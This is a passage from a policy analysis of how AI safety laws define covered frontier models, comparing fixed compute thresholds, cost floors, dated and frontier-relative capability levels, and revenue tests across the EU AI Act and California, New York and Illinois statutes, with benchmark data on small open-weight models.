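Suppose officials revise a threshold of 10^26 FLOP after two years. If they want to hold capability constant and *g* is 6, they should lower it to 2.8 × 10^24. If they want to keep pace with the largest training runs, and those grow fourfold a year, they should raise it to 1.6 × 10^27. The two figures differ by a factor of almost 600, and a statute that requires an agency to update the threshold "as needed" leaves the agency to choose between them.

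Heim and Koessler call the quantity that an equivalence clause depends on "effective compute", meaning the compute a model would have needed if methods had not improved. They advise regulators not to use it yet because researchers disagree about which measure of performance to use, outsiders can't easily check the result, and a company could train its model to do badly on the tests. They also call forecasts of performance before training "highly unreliable", which conflicts with Ball's concession that developers could predict benchmark scores with reasonable certainty. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since a developer copying known methods can predict its scores much better than one trying something new.

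### The European Union's moving definition

The EU's AI Act has the most developed version of a moving threshold. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition has no date. Heim and Koessler infer that it refers to the most advanced models at any given time, because legislators who meant the models of a particular year would have named the year for legal certainty.

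If they are right, the European level rises faster than the threshold in an undated version of the California clause would have, because it rises when the leading companies spend more as well as when methods improve. The undated California threshold would have risen only as methods improved. A university that in 2028 matched the best model of 2024 would be far below the European level.

The Act also presumes, in Article 51(2), that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Unless the Commission raises this figure, the presumption will cover more and more models that fall short of the definition. The burden of proof then falls on the provider, which avoids the extra duties only if it shows that its model is behind the frontier or otherwise poses no systemic risk.

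The Commission may also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are "equivalent" to those of high-impact models, using criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the types of input and output, the number of users, and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model. This is the closest provision to an equivalence clause in a major AI law. Unlike California's clause, it compares models against a standard that changes over time, and officials apply it case by case. Developers therefore do not have to work out before training whether a hypothetical model would have scored as well.

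Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware is a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips don't change the relation between compute and capability. They also criticize the article for leaving out better knowledge about which models are risky. The article also does not specify whether the thresholds should go up or down. Keeping up with the definition of high-impact capabilities means raising the figure, while addressing concern about what 10^25 FLOP can now produce means lowering it.

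### The export rule tied to open-weight models

The United States briefly adopted a reference point that moved for a different reason, the improvement of open-weight models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. Restricting the export of a closed model makes little sense if the buyer can download a more powerful one.

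A moving threshold answers the complaint that a law can go on treating an ability as exceptional after it has become ordinary. The export rule stopped controlling an ability once anyone published a model that had it. That test suited the rule's purpose of keeping an advantage from rival countries, because an ability that everyone has is no longer an advantage. A safety law is meant to prevent harm, and if the best open-weight model can help someone make a weapon, that ability is still dangerous however many people have it. Another developer's model might add to the danger by being cheaper to run or easier to misuse.

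In May 2025, days before the framework's main requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it, so nobody learned how the rule would work in practice.

### How many models each kind of threshold covers

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models different thresholds would cover up to 2028. They projected the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case. They assumed that 40 percent of it would go into training released models, falling to 30 percent from 2027. They divided that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

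The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26, with an interval of 45 to 148. The same study also tested a frontier-relative rule that covers any new model within a factor of ten of the largest one trained so far. The totals for fixed thresholds accumulate from year to year, while those for the relative rule count only each year's new models, so the two are not directly comparable. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives rough annual figures for the fixed thresholds.

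| Year | Total above 10^26 FLOP (median) | New that year | New within a factor of ten of the largest (median and 90 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 7 | 14 (7 to 25) |
| 2026 | 24 | 17 | 15 (6 to 29) |
| 2027 | 47 | 23 | 16 (7 to 31) |
| 2028 | 81 | 34 | 15 (7 to 35) |

In 2025 the relative rule covers more models than the fixed one, but by 2028 it covers fewer than half as many. Its steady count of about fifteen models a year is attractive to a regulator with a fixed staff.

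This steadiness depends on the frontier continuing to rise. In Kumar and Manning's data, the largest model of 2024 (GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) was smaller than the largest of 2023 (Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25). For 2024 their method gives about 31 models within a factor of ten of the largest, twice the figure for later years. When the largest models stop growing, other developers catch up and a relative rule covers more of them. The actual counts also varied in earlier years, from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The method's median was 9 for each year from 2021 to 2023.

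All the past counts fell within the 90 percent intervals, which Kumar and Manning regard as considerable evidence for the forecast. But they fitted the method to data that included the years they checked, 2020 to 2023, so the test is easier than a real forecast. Their database also leaves out many less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. They warn against reading the totals as the number of models the EU will regulate, since some models never reach the European market and others may not count as general-purpose.

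The forecast counts models by compute alone, so it does not account for algorithmic efficiency. An equivalence clause dated to 2024 would cover nearly all of the 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, and also every smaller model that performed as well.

### What the American states adopted

California's second attempt became law on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. According to *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The statute has no performance test or cost floor. The developer of any such model must publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500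 million in the previous calendar year.

California's compute figure includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Heim and Koessler had advised against this in 2024, when later training usually used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training and 14 percent was the most they knew of. Reasoning models have since made the later stages larger, so California's choice now suits the technology better than their advice does. A company that only adapts someone else's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer unless it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the figure.

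The legislature deliberately left the question of widening open. In its findings, it says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledges that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This is close to Greenblatt's position on the cost floor.

SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must recommend whether to change them so that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. The intended direction is clearer than in the EU's provision. The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law applies. An equivalence clause does poorly on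 all three, so the review is unlikely to lead to its return.

Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the compute figures, and the legislature has to pass another bill to make them. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the figures by regulation.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, came closer to equivalence. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by distilling such a model if the distillation run cost more than $5 million. The first version, before the Senate in March 2025, had the distillation clause without the $5 million minimum.

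The clause defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". It therefore compared the smaller model with the actual teacher model, which a developer can run and test. It did not cover a developer who reached the same level independently. The $5 million floor also limited how far the clause could widen. If $100 million bought 10^26 FLOP in 2024, $5 million bought 5 × 10^24, and after five years of hardware improvement at 49 percent a year it would buy about 3.7 × 10^25. Distillation runs smaller than that would then fall outside the clause, however capable the resulting model.

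The clause would mostly not have affected small companies, because the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A start-up that distilled one model for $6 million had no duties under the act. The clause would mainly have affected companies that were already large, by covering smaller versions of their own flagship models or models they had distilled from a rival's.

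Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, but she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. They repeal the whole article that contained the distillation clause and replace it with a new one to align with California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The amended act identifies large developers by the same $500 million revenue test as California's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

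Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, and has no equivalence clause. It adds yearly independent audits for large developers. Starting in 2029, a state agency must report each year and include any recommended updates to the law.

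### Whether revision happens

Revision works only if officials carry it out, and the American record so far gives little reason to expect that they will. President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical thresholds regularly, which Heim and Koessler thought meant examining them at least every couple of months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before its 10^26 threshold had changed, and the government dropped the export rule a few months later. SB 53's first review is not due until January 2027. The governor and legislators did change the RAISE Act quickly, but they did so to settle a disagreement about its scope, and no agency had reviewed the technology.

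The 10^26 FLOP figure from October 2023 appears again in the laws that California passed in 2025 and Illinois passed in 2026. Legislators may have kept it for consistency between states, or because they still thought it sensible. But at a *g* of 6, a developer with 10^26 FLOP could do after three years what would have taken about 2 × 10^28 at the start, so the same number is unlikely to have been right in both 2023 and 2026.

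If officials do nothing, the threshold's original design determines who is covered. A threshold that moves automatically can still handle new frontier models reasonably when officials neglect it. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators should still be able to correct such a threshold.

### Five designs after five years

The table starts from a run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $100 million in 2024 and is among the largest that year. It uses the earlier estimate that a dollar buys 49 percent more compute each year. For algorithmic efficiency it uses a *g* of 3, because a high constant rate is hard to defend over five years, with 6 as an alternative for the dated level. For the largest runs it uses fourfold growth a year, the lower end of the range that Kumar and Manning cite.

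| Design | Example | Who is covered after five years | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | The basic duties in SB 53 | Anyone who trains with more than 10^26 FLOP, for about $14 million | Models just under 10^26 FLOP, which perform like a 2024 run of 2.4 × 10^28 |
| Compute plus a cost floor | SB 1047 as enrolled | Anyone who spends over $100 million on a run, which buys 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Cheaper models, which can perform like a 2024 run of up to 1.8 × 10^29 |
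| Dated performance level | SB 1047 in April 2024 | Anyone who matches the 2024 reference, for about $56,000 (or $1,750 if *g* is 6) | Specialised models with dangerous abilities but ordinary general scores |
| Frontier-relative level | Kumar and Manning's factor of ten | Anyone who trains with more than about 10^28 FLOP, for about $1.4 billion | New models more than about 20 months behind the largest run |
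| Developer size | The heavier duties in SB 53 and in Illinois | Companies with over $500 million in revenue that train with more than 10^26 FLOP | Laboratories with rich investors and few customers |

The costs again cover only the final training run. The table also doesn't show how heavy the duties are. Under a dated level, that depends largely on whether the law has a working exemption.

The 20 months in the fourth row is how long runs that grow fourfold a year take to become ten times larger. A company that repeats the record run of two years earlier therefore has no duties under this threshold, whatever that run's model could do. If the earlier model was dangerous, the new one probably is too, and several companies may by then be able to afford it. Alexander's objection to a threshold that rises past the point of danger applies here. Pilz and colleagues answer that governments and leading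 developers will have used the interval to prepare. That is reasonable for cyberattacks, where stronger models may help defenders find weaknesses first, but much less convincing for biological weapons, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for something that a weaker one helped to make.

A relative level also lets one developer's choices change every other developer's duties. If a company trains a model with ten times the compute of any before it, its closest rivals immediately drop to the edge of coverage. Kumar and Manning's version reduces this problem by fixing the reference for three months at a time. The regulator would still need to know how much compute the largest run used, which companies rarely publish, so the rule would depend on mandatory reporting.

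Greenblatt's reply to worries about the cost floor depends on how long governments have between the first hazardous model and one that costs less than $100 million. The length of that period follows from the same rates. If the first hazardous model costs *M* million dollars, the cost of matching it falls to the floor after

ln(*M* / 100) / ln(*g* × *h*) years

For a $1 billion first model, this gives about 18 months at a *g* of 3, nearly 13 months at 6 and 9 months at 16. For a $300 million one, it gives 6 months at a *g* of 6. California took a year to go from a vetoed bill to a signed one, SB 53, which then gave companies time to prepare. Greenblatt's reply therefore works well if the first dangerous model costs far more than the floor, or if progress is slow, and poorly if the model costs a few hundred million dollars. This period also starts when someone trains the model, which may be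 months before anyone discovers what it can do.

Revenue has even less to do with danger. A company can earn $500 million from advertising or software and train a mediocre model, while a laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales may have one of the best models in the world. The revenue test measures whether a developer can afford to comply, an assurance that critics of the equivalence clause said the clause had removed. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by applying its basic duties to every developer above 10^26 FLOP. The well-funded laboratory would have to publish a report with its model and disclose any critical safety incident, but it would not have to write, publish or follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

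## Which models of 2025 and 2026 the California clause would have covered

By the estimates used so far, the equivalence clause of April 2024 would have covered a hobbyist's own training run about five years after the reference date. Roughly two of those years have passed, so one can compare the start of that forecast with released models. If the April wording were in force today, without the later amendments, the result of that comparison would depend on which model serves as the reference and on whether "hobbyist" means someone who trains a model, adapts one or just runs one.

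### A stand-in for the reference model

The clause's reference was a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. As far as public estimates show, nobody released one that year. The largest 2024 figure in Epoch AI's table of models is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, the same as Kumar and Manning's estimate for GPT-4o. Some 2024 models have no estimate, and the available estimates can be far off. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, the table gives 3.3 × 10^25, about a third of the figure in the law review article cited earlier. The clause did not require the reference model to exist, but anyone applying it to real models has to find a substitute.

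The real models closest to the 10^26 FLOP reference model came out in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3 and that OpenAI used 3.8 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5. Both companies presumably did much of that training in 2024. Because these models used about three and a half to four times the reference model's compute, using them as stand-ins for it probably overstates its capability.

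Comparing these models with small ones requires a measure of general performance, which is what the clause called for. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number and gives more weight to harder benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and says that a value is meaningful only in comparison with other models. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and Grok 3 scores 139.1. The uncertainty range around most scores is several points wide, so a gap of one or two points does not show which model is better.

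GPT-4.5 is the lower stand-in here, but even its score may be too high. Meta's Llama 3.1 models allow a rough check because they share methods and differ mainly in size. ECI rises by about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute between the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models, and by about 9 points when measured from the smallest, 8-billion-parameter model. At those rates, a version of Llama 3.1 trained with 10^26 FLOP would score 131 to 133, and GPT-4.5 scaled down to 10^26 FLOP would score 132 to 135. The estimates agree fairly well, but both use growth rates drawn from only three models from one company.

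The upper stand-in is o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in full in December 2024, which scores 142.7. It applies if "2024 methods" include reasoning, a question the April text left open. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for its training. If that is right, a reasoning model trained with the full 10^26 might have scored about 145 or 146, so o1 could be too low a standard on the strictest reading.

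### Small models against the two stand-ins

A model fits on a consumer graphics card if its parameters fit in the card's memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, has 32 gigabytes. Users commonly compress a model to about four bits per parameter, which lowers quality somewhat. At that size, 35 billion parameters take up about 17.5 gigabytes, so the first four models below run on one card and the other three need a server.

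| Open-weight model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Matches GPT-4.5 (137.6) | Matches o1 (142.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131.0 | No | No |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 131.1 | No | No |
| Magistral Small 1.1 (Mistral) | June 2025 | No estimate | 133.1 | No | No |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (Alibaba, hosted version) | February 2026 | No estimate | 144.1 | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
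| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.7 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, July version (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.0 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 | Yes | Yes |

None of these developers came near the compute test. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro used an estimated tenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so only the equivalence clause could have covered any of them. With GPT-4.5 as the reference, the clause would have applied to DeepSeek-R1 on the day it came out, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. DeepSeek used about a hundredth of GPT-4.5's compute to train R1.

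If the reference is instead the scaled-down model that scores 131 to 135, coverage begins sooner. The clause covered models with "similar or greater" performance, and Phi-4 was arguably similar in December 2024, before the reference year ended. Microsoft had trained it with less than a hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. The clause therefore began to cover models that run on one card in either late 2024 or early 2026, depending on the reference.

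The index has few scores for small models between mid-2025 and early 2026, but individual benchmarks help fill the gap. Epoch AI compared scores up to August 2025 for models that fit on one gaming graphics card with those of frontier models. GPT-4.5 is missing from that comparison, so the table below uses GPT-4.1, a smaller OpenAI model from April 2025 with almost the same ECI (137.5). GPQA Diamond is the science benchmark mentioned earlier, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The last column shows the 2025 version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

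| Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (for the lower stand-in) | Not published | 67 | 81 | 47 |
| o1 (upper stand-in) | Not published | 75 | 84 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 | 27 billion | 43 | 67 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, May 2025 | 8 billion | 61 | 74 | 42 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG), July 2025 | 32 billion | 74 | 82 | 51 |
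| Qwen3 30B-A3B, July 2025 version | 31 billion | 71 | 81 | 53 |
| gpt-oss-20B (OpenAI), August 2025 | 22 billion | 62 | 74 | 49 |

By July 2025 the LG and Alibaba models had matched or passed GPT-4.1 on all three measures and come close to o1 without clearly reaching it. A developer planning a similar training run that summer could reasonably have expected performance similar to GPT-4.1, the lower stand-in, and a cautious lawyer might have told it to assume that the upper one, o1, applied too.

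In February 2026 a small model also passed o1, the upper stand-in. The hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scores slightly above o1 on ECI, though the ranges around the two scores overlap almost entirely. Other small models were stronger still. On a newer and harder version of the Artificial Analysis index, the 35B-A3B model scored 37, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39 and Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, compared with 57 for the best closed models in April 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If ECI ranked the three in the same order, all of them would beat o1. Developers have since released newer small models, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* now ranks Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B highest in that size range.

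Models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop are probably still below the upper stand-in. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) gives the family's 8-billion-parameter model 19 points, about half the score of the 31-billion-parameter model, and the smallest model 15.

### How quickly frontier ability reaches other people's machines

Epoch AI has measured the delay in two ways. It found that anyone with an RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models matching the best of 6 to 12 months before. It also compared the best open-weight models of any size with the most capable models overall. An earlier analysis, with data up to about October 2025, found that the open-weight models trailed by three months on average, or about 7 ECI points. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months and 8 points, but an increase of one month is too small to call a trend.

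Both delays are probably longer than they look. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise for particular benchmarks, and that there is some evidence that open-weight developers in general do the same. In November 2026 Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian statistical model for calculating the index, according to its *Our latest work*, so recalculating could change any of the scores above somewhat.

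Under a clause with a fixed reference, how far open-weight developers trail the frontier matters only until they pass the 2024 level. After that, every later model of ordinary quality and similar size is covered, whether its developer is three months behind or six. The scores above suggest that open-weight developers passed the lower stand-in in January 2025 with server-sized models and around July 2025 with models for one card. They appear to have passed o1 around July 2025 with server-sized models and by February 2026 at the latest with models for one card. Under a frontier-relative threshold, the delay would matter every year, because it would determine whether the open-weight leaders stayed covered.

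### Which benchmark a court would look at

A small model can score as well as the reference model on one test and far below it on another. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with about four billion parameters, scored 61 on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, just above the 60 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October 2024 version. On MMLU-Pro, Hunyuan scored 52 and Claude scored 77. GPQA tests careful reasoning about a few sciences, while MMLU-Pro covers so many subjects that broad factual knowledge raises a model's score. A small model has less room to store facts, and long reasoning can't always make up for missing ones.

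Distilled models likewise keep more of the original model's performance on some benchmarks than on others. In Epoch AI's newsletter, DeepSeek-R1 scores 97.3 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scores 83.9. The score falls from 79.8 to 28.9 on AIME, a harder mathematics contest, and from 71.5 to 33.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to the newsletter, OpenAI's "mini" models also often do worse on tasks that rely heavily on recalling knowledge, even though people who compared answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time.

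Small models tend to come closest to large ones on mathematics and other tasks that depend mainly on reasoning. Code is probably similar, since a coding assistant can test what it writes, but small models fall behind on factual recall. A test of general performance would have stopped a court from relying on one mathematics score. But the text named neither MMLU-Pro nor GPQA, so a developer could have cited MMLU-Pro to argue that its model was outside the clause, and a regulator could have cited GPQA to argue that the model was covered.

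### Who would have owed duties

The person most people picture when they hear "hobbyist" downloads a model and runs it at home. That person had no duties under the spring text. By now most of the strongest models they might download would be covered, so the critics were right about the models. The duties, however, would fall on the companies that trained them, which in the tables above are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, LG, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. (Whether California could enforce its law against a company in Hangzhou or Seoul is a separate problem.)

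Someone who fine-tuned a model was also free of the main duties, however good the result. The best academic example is s1-32B, which researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations released in January 2025. With a small amount of further training, they raised the GPQA Diamond score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B from 47 to about 60, the level of the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A later version of s1 reached nearly 64. Under the spring definition, s1 was a derivative model, so its makers had no duties.

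The exclusion covered companies as well as hobbyists. DeepSeek made the 8-billion-parameter model in the table above by training Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on the outputs of its own much larger model. This greatly improved the small model's abilities, but DeepSeek would have had no duties for the result because it was a modified copy. Alibaba would have been responsible only if the original Qwen3 8B was covered, which is doubtful. If it wasn't, apparently nobody would have owed the main duties for a model that was close to the lower stand-in. The June amendment on derivative models would have fixed this only where the further training used more than a quarter of the original compute.

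The clause could have bound only one of the three, the person who trains a model from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train the April 2025 version of Qwen3 30B-A3B, the model compared earlier with Qwen2.5-72B. At the 2024 price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, that much compute would cost about $800,000. An RTX 5090 can run the model at home, but it performs about 10^14 operations a second at its peak, so training the model on one card would take around 250 years.

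An organisation with a million dollars can rent enough chips, though, and many more organisations have that much than could spend $100 million. The closest real case to the university group that critics worried about is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle that publishes its models, training data and code. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that the institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth of the training tokens. If so, Olmo 3 would probably have at least come close to the lower stand-in, and the institute would have had to claim the limited duty exemption or meet the full duties. The institute is well funded and has professional staff, but it is also the kind of open research group that Wiener's letter did not describe.

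### What it costs to reproduce GPT-2

Hobbyists have already matched an old frontier model, GPT-2, by training from scratch. GPT-2 was one of the most capable language models in the world when OpenAI announced it in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has estimated that training the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, cost about $43,000 at the time. In 2024 he reproduced it for under $700. By early 2026 his open-source project nanochat could train a model of about the same ability for roughly $73, in three hours on a rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

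In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers also compete on a smaller target, racing to train a model to the error rate of Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2 on the same eight chips. The time to beat fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes by 2025. Because the hardware stayed the same, all of the gain came from better methods. But the contestants were tuning for one number at a tiny scale, and many of their tricks may not carry over to larger models.

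A fall from $43,000 to $73 in seven years is nearly 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. This is slower than the rates assumed earlier, even though it includes savings from cheaper hardware. If the cost of matching the 2024 reference fell at that rate, it would still be about $1 million after five years, far more than a hobbyist could afford. But Alibaba's final run seems to have reached the lower stand-in for less than that in about a year, with the help of reasoning training and perhaps data from larger models. Nobody used either method to reproduce GPT-2 in 2019, so the GPT-2 record probably understates how fast the cost of matching the 2024 reference will fall.

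It is a better guide to who takes part. GPT-2 cost $43,000 when it was new, which a person with a good salary could almost have paid. The 2024 reference cost more than two thousand times as much. After the same 600-fold reduction, it would cost about $170,000 seven years later, which a small company or university department could pay but few people would spend on a hobby. The $1,750 project of 2029 is possible only if costs keep falling about as fast as they have in the last two years. So far there is no sign that anyone training a model from scratch on a private budget has come near the level of GPT-4.5, let alone o1.

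## Whether a fixed level of capability stays dangerous

The April 2024 clause would by now cover most of the strongest open-weight models that people download. Whether that is a fault depends partly on whether models at the 2024 level are dangerous, and whether they stay dangerous once many people have them. Supporters of a fixed level usually think harm depends on what a model can do. Their opponents think it also depends on people's defenses against attack, which can improve.

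A small formula helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose *N* people can use a model with some dangerous ability, a share *a* of them attempt an attack in a given year, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each success does damage *d*. The expected harm in a year is

H = N × a × p × d

Cheaper training raises *N*, and open release raises it immediately. If the danger lies in the model, *p* and *d* hardly change, because a model that gives useful help with an attack in 2024 gives the same help in 2029. Harm then grows at least as fast as access. It probably grows faster, because *a* also rises as the ability spreads from a few companies with a lot to lose to a wider group that includes some people who want to use it for an attack.

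Barnett takes this view of the most extreme cases, and *The Closing Window* defines a catastrophically dangerous model without setting a date after which the danger lapses. Barnett also points out that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To contain a dangerous model after its release, governments would therefore have to watch even the small clusters of chips that could run it.

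In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that advanced models could make very harmful attacks much easier, that some people would certainly try them, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she disagrees about what follows, because she thinks *p* and *d* can fall.

### How an old level can become safer

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces the path from a model to its harms: somebody develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Most AI policy acts on development and spread. The paper defines adaptation as action on the later steps, taking the ability and its spread as given. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more expensive to attempt, which lowers *a*. Defence lowers *p*, for example by finding and fixing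 software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Remedy lowers *d*, as backup power does for a hospital when the grid fails.

Two historical examples are pedestrian accidents and smoking in Britain, both of which rose and later fell. Britain set speed limits and ran safety campaigns rather than banning cars, and people became more careful. A 1920 law that defined a dangerous car by its top speed would now cover every car on the road, although a car travelling at that speed is much less dangerous on a modern street.

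Bernardi and colleagues argue that rules targeting an absolute level of capability would affect a growing number of small actors, someday perhaps individual citizens. They call this impractical and undesirable. They think rules based on relative performance may stay workable for longer, but only if adaptation accompanies them.

Toner similarly distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Watching the few largest training runs can show how close companies are to a major advance, but stopping novices from attacking a power grid requires controlling a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment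 Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* also uses the nuclear comparison, arguing that nuclear controls were very costly but at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium.

Her alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between when a frontier model first shows an ability and when models with that ability become widely available. She suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security against cyberattacks, and preparing for biological threats by screening orders for sensitive materials, developing broad-spectrum medicines and stockpiling protective equipment. She would lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new abilities and by getting better at forecasting them. Pilz and colleagues also want governments to prepare during this interval.

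According to Pilz and colleagues, the danger from a fixed level of capability depends on whether defenders' models are far enough ahead of those attackers use, and whether defenders have permission to act. A defensive system may need access to sensitive networks, and protecting people from manipulation might involve reading their private messages. Companies may also have no reason to build defences unless a government pays for them.

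The most serious difficulty is that societies adapt slowly. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. President Biden's executive order addressed the screening of synthetic DNA in October 2023. In November 2026 the Homeland Security News Wire listed a *Science* report that new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA had drawn tempered praise from biosecurity experts. Three years is quick for a government, but long compared with the gap between frontier and open-weight models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a British AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It will be some time before anyone can say how much the lab has reduced *p*.

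Toner thinks societies may not adapt in time if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking. She argues only that working on adaptation does more good than trying to stop the spread indefinitely.

### When the ability is already everywhere

Another argument for no longer regulating an old capability level is that a new model at that level adds little risk if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) focuses on marginal risk, the extra risk from an open model compared with closed models or existing tools such as web search. In its six-step method, an analyst identifies the threat and who poses it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence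 of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties.

When they applied this to seven published studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six, though they noted that an incomplete study can still be right. In their own analysis of automated tools that find software weaknesses, they judged the added risk from open models low in early 2024, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. In their other example, fake sexual images of real people, they judged the added risk considerable because the software runs on ordinary phones and laptops, people have used it to do serious harm, and defence seems hard. Old versions of this technology did not become safer as they spread, although image generators are not the kind of model that SB 1047 was about.

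According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus had formed that people should judge the risks of open release this way. OpenAI used a version of this approach for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to "differential harm", the change in what a malicious user could do compared with existing technology, because OpenAI could do little after release. The comparison included three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

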